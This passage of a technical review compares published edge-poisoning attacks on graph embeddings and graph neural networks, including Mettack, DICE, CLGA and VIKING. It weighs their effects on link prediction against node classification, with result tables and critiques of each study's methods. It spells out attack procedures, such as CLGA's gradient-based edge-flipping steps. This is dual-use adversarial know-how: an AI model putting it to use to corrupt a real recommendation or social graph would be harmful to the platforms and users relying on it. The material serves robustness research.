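| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.433 | 0.918 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.570 | 0.893 | 0.880 |

With equal numbers of edges and non-edges, random scoring gives an average precision of 0.5, and the worst possible ranking gives about 0.31. The chosen additions therefore made DeepWalk no better than random on Cora and worse than random on Citeseer, where it tended to rank non-edges above edges. On Citeseer, 25 additions, less than 1% of its edges, lowered DeepWalk's score from 0.940 to 0.810.

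Adding random edges had almost no effect at this budget. Adding edges between pairs of nodes with the highest combined degree had little effect on Cora, but lowered DeepWalk's score to 0.828 on Citeseer. The robustness of link prediction to poisoning therefore depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the edges.

The results disagree with those of Bojchevski and Günnemann. The damage is much greater despite a smaller budget, and additions work better than deletions. The two experiments differ in the number of dimensions, the mix of test pairs and the method of searching for edges, any of which could contribute to the disagreement. Adjusting all the weights gradually may find combinations of additions that work together, which scoring flips one at a time would miss. Running both attacks on the same test set would show whether the search method is responsible.

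Both attacks also assume that the attacker knows which pairs the experimenter will test. A shop's competitor may well want to change particular recommendations, but someone who wants to spoil a platform's friend suggestions can't know which friendships will form next. Damage to links the attacker didn't target could be much smaller.

### How the attack changes one link

Sun and colleagues ran each integrity attack on 32 target pairs. The attacker could edit edges at the two target nodes in the direct version, but only edges elsewhere in the indirect version. To raise the score of a pair (i, j), the direct attack tended to connect i to neighbours of j, and j to neighbours of i. A simple rule that connects both nodes to the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank worked about as well. The indirect attack connected neighbours of i to neighbours of j.

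These edits fake the evidence that link prediction normally uses, such as common neighbours. In the six-person graph, an attacker who wants a platform to suggest that a and e meet could add the edge (a, d), making d a common friend of both.

Lowering a score by adding edges took less skill. On Cora, adding random edges at the target nodes lowered DeepWalk's similarity score by as much as 0.8, about as much as the optimised attack did. New random neighbours pull a node away from its old surroundings wherever those neighbours are in the graph, but to raise a particular score, the attacker must pull two nodes towards each other.

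Sun and colleagues built a network of 1,000 authors, half in security and half in machine learning and data mining. Only 3.6% of its edges joined authors in different fields. They picked one author from each field and lowered the pair's similarity from 0.67 to 0.37 by deleting five edges elsewhere in the network. The two most important of these edges were on the shortest path between the two authors.

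In an attack on this network's whole test set, 39 of the first 40 added edges joined authors in different fields. About 21 of 40 would have done so if the edges had been added at random. An attack aimed at links can therefore choose the same kind of edge as an attack that uses labels to harm classification.

The chosen edges also damaged methods other than the one used to choose them. Sun and colleagues tested this with DeepWalk, LINE, node2vec, spectral clustering and a graph autoencoder, which is a neural network that learns vectors from which it can reproduce the edges. Edges chosen to attack DeepWalk transferred best, and added edges transferred better than deleted ones. The graph autoencoder was the most robust of the five methods.

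### Which flips change link predictions most

The attacks described so far select edges but do not show what makes an edge important for link prediction. *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by measuring the effect of single edge flips. It uses Conditional Network Embedding, which fits vectors to make the observed graph as probable as possible. The model gives a probability for every link directly, so it needs no separate scorer.

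To measure the effect of flipping the pair (i, j), they retrain the model and compare each link's probability before the flip, p, with its probability afterwards, q:

$$s(i,j)=\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\Big[p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Retraining took 45 seconds per flip on PolBlogs, so testing all 746,031 pairs would take more than a year. Chen and colleagues therefore derived an approximation that assumes only the two nodes in the flipped pair move. It takes about a thousandth of a second per flip, or a quarter of an hour for all the pairs. On five graphs, its ranking of the flips agreed closely with the ranking from full retraining.

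In a network of 105 books about US politics, where edges join books that people often bought together, the most influential changes were adding or deleting edges between books of different political leanings. The most influential deletion had a score of 16.91 and removed a book's only link to another community. The least influential deletion had a score of 0.033 and removed an edge between two well-connected liberal books. Deleting such an edge changes little because each book still has many neighbours in the same community.

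Chen and colleagues conclude that DICE may not be suitable for attacking link prediction. They agree that an attacker should add edges between groups, but argue that the attacker should also delete edges between groups, rather than within them as DICE does. For classification, the neighbour vote suggests deleting edges within groups, because cutting an edge between nodes with different labels makes the true label easier to recognise. If this is right, the same kind of added edge is most harmful in both tasks, but the most harmful deletions differ.

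The evidence for this is limited, however. The embeddings of the book network had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to represent who is connected to whom inside a community. Predictions there were never precise, so deleting an edge could hardly change them. The score also measures how much predictions change, not whether they get worse, because the experiment withheld no edges for testing. A flip that corrects many predictions would score as highly as one that ruins them. The effects of single deletions also may not add up. Removing one of a book's 20 links within its community does little, but removing 15 would destroy most of the evidence for the others.

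### Attacking the training process

Graph neural networks let an attacker compute gradients more directly, because the output depends on the adjacency matrix through differentiable steps. For classification, Nettack (2018) simplified a graph convolutional network by removing its non-linear steps. According to Bojchevski and Günnemann, this gives a formula for how each edit changes the predicted label probabilities, and the attack makes the edits with the best scores. The formula treats the trained weights as fixed, although poisoning changes them too.

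Zügner and Günnemann's meta-gradient attack of 2019, usually called Mettack, takes the training into account. If θ holds the network's weights and α is the learning rate, each training step computes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,A)$$

so the final weights depend on the graph A through every step. A meta-gradient follows this dependence back through the whole of training, to find how the attacker's loss at the end would respond to a small change in each edge. The attacker then adds or deletes the edges with the strongest effect.

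*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to the variational graph autoencoder, which uses a graph neural network to turn each node into a probability distribution over vectors and learns to reproduce the edges from them. The attacker trains a substitute model, adds up the attack loss over all training steps, and computes one meta-gradient from the total. The attacker then goes through the node pairs from the largest meta-gradient value to the smallest, adding an absent edge if the value is positive and deleting an existing edge if it is negative, until the budget runs out.

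They tried to make the victim predict a link that doesn't exist, or miss one that does, with 20 attempts per setting. The table shows the share of successful attempts with a budget of 1% of the edges:

| Attack | Cora, create | Citeseer, create | Pubmed, create | Cora, hide | Citeseer, hide | Pubmed, hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| DICE | 60% | 50% | 55% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
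| Earlier meta-gradient attack | 65% | 60% | 65% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 100% | 100% | 90% | 45% | 45% | 40% |

For all the attacks, creating a false link was much easier than hiding a true one. One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but it contradicts the tables and the explanation that follows. With only 20 attempts, a difference of five percentage points amounts to one attempt. The new method's advantage is therefore reasonably clear for creating links but not for hiding them.

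The asymmetry may have a technical cause. On a sparse graph, the training loss that Li and colleagues describe gives each true edge several hundred times the weight of a non-edge, which pushes the model towards predicting links. Their procedure also has no rule against flipping the target pair itself. If the attack sometimes added the edge it was meant to make the model predict, some of its successes would show only that the model reproduces edges from its training graph.

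The budgets are again hard to compare with those for classification. A budget of 1% of the edges allows about 54 changes on Cora, all aimed at a single link, and more than 400 on Pubmed. Raising the budget to 5% improved the results only slightly.

Li and colleagues also attacked whole test sets. AUC and average precision fell further as the budget grew, and their attack lowered both slightly more than the others did. On Cora, their attack with a 20% budget increased the number of edges from 4,488 to 5,358, so it mostly added edges, like the most effective attacks on DeepWalk. The average clustering coefficient rose from 0.24 to 0.30. Random additions would normally lower it, so many of the false edges must have completed triangles, which gives unconnected nodes false common neighbours.

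### Classification attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Researchers have developed many more attacks on classification than on links, but Ngo and colleagues found that the success of classification attacks often depends on the test conditions. They compared six published attacks and a simple rule of their own, which edits edges to nodes chosen by degree and features. They allowed each attack one to five changes per target and tested it on graph neural networks with and without defences.

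These are the percentages of targets misclassified after one change, when the victim trains on the poisoned graph. FGA is a gradient-based attack. The defended model is GNNGuard for the first three graphs and RUNG for the two heterophilic ones, Squirrel and Chameleon:

| Graph | Nettack | FGA | Simple rule | Nettack, defended | FGA, defended | Simple rule, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
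| Cora | 33.5 | 30.0 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Citeseer | 36.4 | 31.9 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Pubmed | 34.1 | 35.3 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Squirrel | 2.8 | 63.9 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| Chameleon | 7.9 | 66.4 | 35.6 | 7.3 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

Nettack is eight years old, but it was still the best attack on homophilic graphs, with an average rank of 1.65 over all budgets when the victim models trained on the poisoned graph. On heterophilic graphs it was among the worst, while the simple rule ranked near the top. The simple rule's results there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points on Squirrel.

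On homophilic graphs, defences removed most of the differences between attacks. With GNNGuard, one change made the model misclassify only 5.9% of targets on average, and the simple rule often did as well as the optimised attacks. But on Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no attack had any effect and it got a perfect robustness score even though the model no longer used the graph.

High-degree nodes were hard to attack even without a defence, with misclassification rates between 5% and 28% on the homophilic graphs. The optimised attack on DeepWalk did misclassify high-degree nodes, but its budget grew with their degree.

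Most of the attacks were also too slow for larger graphs. On a citation graph with 169,343 papers, only two of the published attacks and the simple rule finished within the 120-hour limit. The best of them, SGA, restricts its search to the area around the target. With five changes per target, it caused a graph convolutional network to misclassify 59% of the targets and GraphSAGE to misclassify 75%. A graph's size therefore doesn't protect individual nodes from an attack that can search only the area around them.

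The victim model's training also affected the attack's success. For one model, choosing settings by validation performance instead of using fixed settings changed SGA's success rate by an average of 15 percentage points.

### Classifiers that read the text

The models attacked in the benchmark used conventional node features, such as the words in a paper. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tests features from language models, which can represent what a text means. The experiments combine eight ways of producing these features with three graph neural networks. In one of the eight, TAPE, GPT-3.5 writes explanations of each text, and a smaller language model turns the text and explanations into vectors. Another takes vectors directly from LLaMA-2.

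The next table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network after Nettack has made up to five changes at each target node, with the relative drop in brackets. All the targets had more than ten edges:

| Graph | Conventional features | TAPE | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.2% (32.0%) | 65.4% (21.3%) | 60.6% (30.2%) |
| Pubmed | 70.9% (20.7%) | 84.8% (6.2%) | 79.6% (12.1%) |
| Amazon products | 75.1% (11.3%) | 85.5% (3.4%) | 80.1% (9.2%) |
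| Computer science papers from 2023 on | 56.4% (17.7%) | 67.3% (12.5%) | 62.2% (18.3%) |

The better features help, but not in every combination. For example, a graph attention network on Cora was less accurate after the attack with vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large than with conventional features (52.1% against 54.0%), and its accuracy fell by a larger proportion.

A language model might have seen the benchmark papers and their subjects during training, which would make it look robust. The last graph in the table reduces this risk because its papers are newer than many of the models' training data. The researchers also fine-tuned one model on increasing shares of the test data. Its accuracy under attack rose, but the relative drop in accuracy stayed about the same, so leaked answers probably don't explain the smaller drops.

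A more likely reason is that the features already contain much of the label information. On Pubmed, 75.7% of a paper's nearest neighbours by conventional features shared its label, compared with 91.8% by TAPE features.

Even with conventional features, the graph convolutional network was still 74.6% accurate after Mettack changed 20% of Cora's edges, a relative drop of 7.9%. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the same attack with the same nominal budget reduced the accuracy of that kind of network from 83.1% to 32.0%. Differences in the version of the attack, the substitute model used to choose the edges or the victim's training could explain the gap.

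The researchers also poisoned the text by adding typos, replacing words or rewriting sentences. This did less harm than changing edges. Combining text and edge changes could do more harm. On Pubmed, rewriting sentences after a Mettack attack lowered the accuracy of one of the strongest models from 84.7% to 77.1%.

The paper tests only node classification, but claims that its results "naturally generalize" to other graph tasks because those tasks all rely on passing information along edges. This is doubtful for link prediction. In a citation network, an article's text can reveal its subject without any edges, but hundreds of articles may be about equally similar, and the text often can't show which of them cite one another. Given the same false edges, good text features would therefore probably protect a classifier more than a link predictor.

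## The same attack scored on classification and link prediction

Mara and colleagues used sparse graphs for classification and dense ones for reconstruction, so the gap they found may come from the graphs. Isolating the effect of the task requires poisoning one graph, training the same method on it and scoring both tasks. Two experiments come close, but with link prediction instead of reconstruction. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared six attacks on three graphs. *VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) compared random deletions with two kinds of chosen deletion.

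In both experiments, attacks that chose edges by their labels usually harmed classification more than link prediction. Attacks that didn't use labels sometimes harmed link prediction more, as random deletions did on Cora.

### An attack on contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a graph neural network without labels. It makes two copies of the graph, randomly alters each one, for example by dropping some edges and hiding some node features, and computes a vector for every node in each copy. Training pulls each node's two vectors together and pushes the vectors of different nodes apart. Zhang and colleagues attacked GCA, a contrastive learning method, configured to drop 30% of the edges from one copy and 40% from the other.

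For node i, with vector $u_i$ in the first copy and $v_i$ in the second, the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{s(u_i,v_i)}{s(u_i,v_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[s(u_i,u_j)+s(u_i,v_j)\big]}$$

The function s(x, y) is exp(sim(x, y)/τ), where sim(x, y) is the similarity of the two vectors, such as their cosine, and τ is a constant (here 0.4). The total sums this over all nodes, taking each copy in turn as the first.

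In the six-person graph, person a has ten counterexamples, two for each of the other five people. If a's two vectors have a similarity of 1 and all the counterexamples have a similarity of 0, the loss is 0.60. If the similarity between a's two vectors falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 1.35. The other chess players count as counterexamples just as much as the rowers do, so a low loss requires vectors that distinguish individuals as well as groups.

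The attack, called CLGA, looks for edge changes that raise this loss:

1. Train GCA on the current graph.
2. Make several pairs of altered copies and compute the loss on each pair.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every entry in each copy's adjacency matrix, and add up all the gradients.
4. Flip the node pair with the largest gradient in a usable direction, which means adding an absent edge if the gradient is positive or deleting an existing one if it is negative.
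5. Bar that pair from further changes, and start again until the budget runs out.

Adding the gradients removes a side effect of the random copies. If an edge survives in only one copy, the loss is very sensitive to it simply because the copies disagree there. With drop rates of 30% and 40%, this happens to nearly half of the edges. Its gradients in the two copies have opposite signs, so they largely cancel, and what remains is a better guide to the edge's importance in the original graph.

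The attack is slow because it retrains GCA after every flip, so a budget of 10% on Cora requires 527 rounds of training. The attack also needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, although an attacker could save memory by considering only part of the graph.

### What the attack did to both tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained GCA on each poisoned graph and averaged the results of ten runs. For classification, they fitted logistic regression to the vectors. For link prediction, they trained GCA on only 70% of the edges and scored node pairs with a small neural network on top of the vectors. The two tasks therefore used different embeddings of the same poisoned graph, which was unavoidable because link prediction needs withheld edges.

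They give no scores for the clean graphs, so their results show only how performance changes as the budget grows from 1% to 10%. The last column gives the fall as a share of the distance between the score at 1% and chance, taking chance as an AUC of 0.5 or as one divided by the number of labels:

| Graph and score | 1% | 5% | 10% | Fall from 1% to 10% | Share of distance to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
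| Cora, accuracy | 0.732 | 0.719 | 0.681 | 0.050 | 9% |
| Cora, link AUC | 0.901 | 0.874 | 0.842 | 0.059 | 15% |
| Citeseer, accuracy | 0.637 | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.100 | 21% |
| Citeseer, link AUC | 0.911 | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.050 | 12% |
| PolBlogs, accuracy | 0.809 | 0.794 | 0.773 | 0.036 | 12% |
| PolBlogs, link AUC | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.002 | 1% |

The attack hurt link prediction more than classification on Cora, but hurt classification more on the other two graphs. Some labels are more common than others in Cora, and always guessing the most common one would be right about 30% of the time. If we take that as chance, the attack removed 12% of the gap between chance and the original classification accuracy, still less than the 15% for link prediction.

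The missing clean scores probably don't change this pattern. If we use the best score after any attack on a graph as an estimate of its clean score, then at a budget of 10%, classification loses 14% and link prediction 18% on Cora, 25% and 15% on Citeseer, and 15% and 2% on PolBlogs.

The PolBlogs figures should be read with some caution. The graph has no node features, so Zhang and colleagues gave each blog 32 random numbers as features. They also used a version with 1,490 blogs, 268 more than the connected version. Random features don't help a classifier predict the political leaning of a blog without links, which may be why accuracy was only about 0.81 even at a budget of 1%. On the connected version, most of Gupta and Chakraborty's classifiers scored about 0.95 on the clean graph.

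### Five other attacks on the same graphs

Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests with DICE, Mettack, the general attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann, and PGD and MinMax, two attacks that use gradients to raise a model's classification loss. The table shows how many percentage points each score fell as the budget rose from 1% to 10%. A negative number means the score rose.

| Attack | Cora, labels | Cora, links | Citeseer, labels | Citeseer, links | PolBlogs, labels | PolBlogs, links |
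|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLGA | 5.0 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | −1.8 | 0.6 | −1.7 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| DICE | 4.7 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| PGD | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| MinMax | 14.5 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | – |
| Mettack | 14.2 | 5.1 | 29.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

(The MinMax entry for links on PolBlogs is missing because the paper prints the Citeseer numbers there again, probably by mistake.)

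Classification fell by more points than link prediction in 13 of the 17 comparisons. As a share of the distance to chance, classification fell more in 12, because link prediction had the larger drop under DICE on Cora by that measure.

These counts overstate the evidence that classification is more fragile, because the selection of attacks is biased towards damaging it. DICE, PGD, MinMax and Mettack all use labels, and the last three are designed to raise a classification loss. CLGA and the attack by Bojchevski and Günnemann target an embedding, and none of the six targets link prediction. A fair comparison would include an attack designed for link prediction, such as Sun and colleagues', and score it on classification too.

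The link prediction scores may also be flawed. Zhang and colleagues say that they generated the poisoned graphs before giving them to GCA, but they don't specify whether they withheld the test edges before or after the attack. If they withheld them afterwards, the test set counted some false edges as correct answers. With a 10% budget spent entirely on additions, one in eleven tested links would be false. If the model ranked these false links no higher than ordinary non-edges, they alone would lower the AUC on Cora by about 3.3 points between budgets of 1% and 10%, more than half of the fall under CLGA. The AUC fell very little under PGD and Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack, which suggests that false edges did not enter the test set, unless those two attacks mostly deleted edges.

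### DeepWalk on the same poisoned graphs

GCA uses node features, unlike the methods that Mara and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues also trained DeepWalk and a graph convolutional network on three of the poisoned versions of Cora, which gives a more direct comparison. Each cell gives the scores at budgets of 1% and 10%, with the fall as a share of the distance to chance in brackets:

| Attack | DeepWalk, accuracy | DeepWalk, link AUC | Convolutional network, accuracy | Convolutional network, link AUC |
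|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mettack | 0.677 to 0.555 (23%) | 0.878 to 0.832 (12%) | 0.783 to 0.633 (23%) | 0.866 to 0.818 (13%) |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 0.683 to 0.628 (10%) | 0.885 to 0.881 (1%) | 0.824 to 0.795 (4%) | 0.868 to 0.854 (4%) |
| CLGA | 0.672 to 0.638 (7%) | 0.880 to 0.839 (11%) | 0.786 to 0.769 (3%) | 0.867 to 0.815 (14%) |

With DeepWalk, all three rows use the same graph, method and budget, but Mettack harmed classification about twice as much as link prediction, while CLGA harmed link prediction more. The choice of edges therefore affects which task is harmed more, as well as the size of the damage.

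A plausible explanation is that the attacks try to raise different losses. Mettack's loss depends only on labels, so making two papers on the same subject harder to tell apart does not help the attack. CLGA's contrastive loss treats those two papers as a negative pair, so any change that makes individual papers harder to tell apart raises the loss. Link prediction needs these finer distinctions. However, the evidence is thin, because the study gives no standard deviations and CLGA did more harm to classification on Citeseer and PolBlogs when the model was GCA.

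### Deletions with a clean baseline

Gupta and Chakraborty do give clean scores. Their attack, VIKING, uses labels more systematically than DICE. It computes the share of each node's neighbours that have the node's own label, and combines these shares into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. It then makes the flips that lower this number most. If a node has two neighbours and only one shares its label, deleting the edge to that neighbour lowers the share from a half to zero. If all of a node's neighbours share its label, deleting one edge leaves the share at 1, unless it was the node's only edge. The best deletions are therefore often at nodes whose neighbours have mixed labels, whereas DICE picks among same-label edges at random.

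After the attack, Gupta and Chakraborty relearned the embeddings, trained a classifier on 10% of the labels, and scored pairs of nodes by the cosine of their vectors. They report link prediction only for deletions, so the table compares it with classification after deletions:

| Graph | Method | Micro F1, clean | Micro F1, poisoned | Average precision, clean | Average precision, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
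| Cora | DeepWalk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Cora | node2vec | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cora | LINE | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Citeseer | node2vec | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Citeseer | LINE | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| PolBlogs | node2vec | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| PolBlogs | LINE | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

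In absolute terms, link prediction lost more on Citeseer, classification lost more on PolBlogs, and the two losses were close on Cora. Every graph had a budget of 1,000 deletions, which is 6% of the edges in PolBlogs and 12.5% in Cora. For Citeseer, Gupta and Chakraborty list 7,388 edges and a budget of 18.74%, but these figures are inconsistent. They probably counted each edge in both directions, as Bojchevski and Günnemann did, in which case they deleted about 27% of the graph. Differences between the graphs therefore partly reflect the share of edges deleted, but the number of deletions was the same for both tasks on each graph.

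Comparing the losses with chance requires the number of non-edges in each test, which the paper does not state, but the scores allow an estimate. A graph convolutional network had an average precision of 0.08 on the poisoned Citeseer graph. That test must have had more than five non-edges for every edge, because otherwise even the worst possible ranking would have scored higher. Random scoring would then give less than 0.17. With chance anywhere between 0 and 0.17, the link scores on Citeseer fell by 15% to 21% of the distance to chance, and the classification scores by 19% to 21%. The larger absolute loss for links therefore does not show that link prediction is more fragile.

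On PolBlogs, two of the three methods predicted links poorly even on the clean graph, so the attack could not lower their scores much. The node2vec score rose from 0.37 to 0.41 after random deletions, so its fall to 0.33 under attack may not mean much. On an artificial graph with communities, poisoning improved DeepWalk's link prediction by 1% to 13%. Gupta and Chakraborty suggest that the graph's sparsity might be responsible, but its mean degree is 22, compared with 5.7 for Cora. Cosine similarity may be a poor way to score links in some of these graphs.

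### Random and chosen deletions on Cora

The most informative part of the experiment compares three ways of choosing which 1,000 edges to delete from Cora. Each cell gives the loss in micro F1 for labels, followed by the loss in average precision for links:

| Method | Random | Bojchevski and Günnemann | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, by factorisation | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
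| DeepWalk, by skip-gram | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| node2vec | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| LINE | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

Random deletions harmed link prediction more with all four methods, though for LINE the difference is within rounding error. The argument about common neighbours predicts this result for a sparse graph.

Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack reversed the order for three of the methods. It did hardly more harm to link prediction than random deletions did, and slightly less with LINE and the skip-gram version of DeepWalk, but it did much more harm to classification. Their paper did not show how well link prediction works on graphs poisoned by the general attack. In both later experiments with DeepWalk on Cora, classification suffered more than link prediction. With the skip-gram version, Gupta and Chakraborty found losses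 of 0.07 for classification and 0.02 for link prediction, while Zhang and colleagues found losses of 0.055 and 0.004 on a slightly different version of the graph.

It is odd that an attack that doesn't use labels affects them so selectively. Perhaps the edges that matter most to DeepWalk's loss also keep groups of papers connected, but this is only a guess.

Gupta and Chakraborty's link scores are open to doubt because their average precision of 0.95 on the clean Cora graph is higher than the 0.917 that Sun and colleagues got for DeepWalk. Sun and colleagues tested on equal numbers of edges and non-edges, which was an easier test if Gupta and Chakraborty used the same mix of pairs on Cora as on Citeseer. Gupta and Chakraborty do not describe withholding any edges. If the tested edges were in the graph they embedded, the test was closer to reconstruction than to link prediction, and random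 deletions would have removed some of the tested edges.

### Half the edges missing

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* presents a much larger benchmark, GRL-Safety, with twelve methods and twenty-five datasets. The losses of almost 10 points for DeepWalk and node2vec come from its most severe structural test, which randomly deleted half the edges of four graphs and left both methods about 50% accurate. A graph attention network lost only 1.51 points and was still 73.7% accurate, but it also had a vector representing each node's text, which the deletions left intact.

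According to the paper's appendix, the deletions happen after training, with the model's parameters frozen. This can't be literally true of DeepWalk and node2vec, because with frozen vectors the drop would have been zero. The vectors must have been relearned on the damaged graph. The classifier was probably refitted too, because a new training run generally gives nodes new coordinates, which the old classifier could not use.

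If so, the results for DeepWalk and node2vec measure the effect of poisoning, while those for the attention network measure the effect of a test-time perturbation. The gap of about eight points between them then reflects both this difference and the text features.

GRL-Safety plots link prediction AUC against the share of deleted edges but gives no table of values. The curves cannot show which tasks the deletions harm most, because the benchmark has no node classification scores for the three datasets used. Two of these are knowledge graphs, in which edges are facts about pairs of entities, and the third contains film ratings.

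### A different dataset for each task

Rullens (2024) set out to rank the tasks directly in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The impact of Graph Neural Network task types*. He trained a graph convolutional network and a graph attention network on node classification, link prediction and graph classification, which assigns a label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. He then removed edges, removed nodes or rewired edges at random, and measured how much micro F1 fell.

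| Network | Change to the graph | Most affected | Second | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Edges or nodes removed | Graph classification | Link prediction and node classification, roughly tied | – |
| Attention | Edges or nodes removed | Link prediction | Graph classification | Node classification |
| Either | Edges rewired | Link prediction | Node classification | Graph classification |

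Link prediction was the most fragile task in four of Rullens's six experiments, and node classification in none. Mara and colleagues' result would suggest the opposite, but the two are hardly comparable. Rullens perturbed the graphs after training, which is not poisoning. He also used a different dataset for each task: Pubmed for node classification, Cora for link prediction and a set of 188 molecules for graph classification. As in the main experiment, the ranking could therefore reflect the datasets as much as the tasks.

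Rullens's choice of score may also have made link prediction look worse. The model gave each pair of nodes a value between 0.5 and 1, and he counted values above 0.75 as predicted links so that he could use F1 for all three tasks. In a standard graph autoencoder, 0.75 corresponds to a dot product of 1.10. If a perturbation shortened all the vectors by 10%, a pair with a dot product of 1.30 would drop to 1.05 and stop counting as a link. AUC would not change, because it depends only on the ranking of pairs, which would stay the same.

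The score also affected the rewiring results. The loss in link prediction levelled off at around 36%, and Rullens suggests that the predictions had already become as bad as they could get. The tasks also had different chance levels, because links had two possible answers and Pubmed papers had three possible labels. He names this as a limitation.

Comparing the two networks is more useful, because the datasets stayed the same. Under edge removal, link prediction was level with node classification in the convolutional network but clearly worse in the attention network. How the tasks rank can therefore depend on the model, even when the graphs and the edits do not change.

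### Newer attacks and defences

Most newer work does not compare the two tasks, partly because researchers often treat them as separate problems. Li and colleagues, for example, put attacks on node classification and link prediction into different categories, and tested their own only on link prediction. *SA2GFM* (2025), which presents a model trained to work across many graphs, tests poisoning on node and graph classification, but not on link prediction.

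*Devil's Hand* (2025) scores both tasks on graphs whose users protect their privacy by adding noise to their data before sharing it. The attack distorts the embedding of a target node, and the damage spreads along edges to its neighbours. Link prediction suffered a large loss, and the paper describes the trends as similar to those for classification. This means that both tasks responded in much the same way to the amount of privacy noise, but one could still have lost far more than the other. The attack also works partly through false node features, so the result would not carry over directly to methods that learn from edges alone.

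A defence can be independent of the task as well. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, define the vulnerability of an embedding method as

$$\mathrm{GRV}(e)=I\big(S;e(S)\big)-\inf_{S'}I\big(S';e(S')\big)$$

S is the graph with its node features, e(S) is its embedding, and S′ ranges over every version an attacker could produce within the budget. I is mutual information, which measures how much one learns about the graph from its embedding. The difference is the information that the worst attack destroys, whatever the embedding is later used for.

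Xu and colleagues trained a graph neural network to keep this loss small, and tested it under attack on three tasks. It beat the best competing method by an average of 1.8% on node classification, 1.8% on link prediction and 45.8% on community detection. These gains compare the two methods on the attacked graph, not the network's own performance before and after the attack, so the equal gains on the first two tasks don't imply that the attacks harm both tasks equally.
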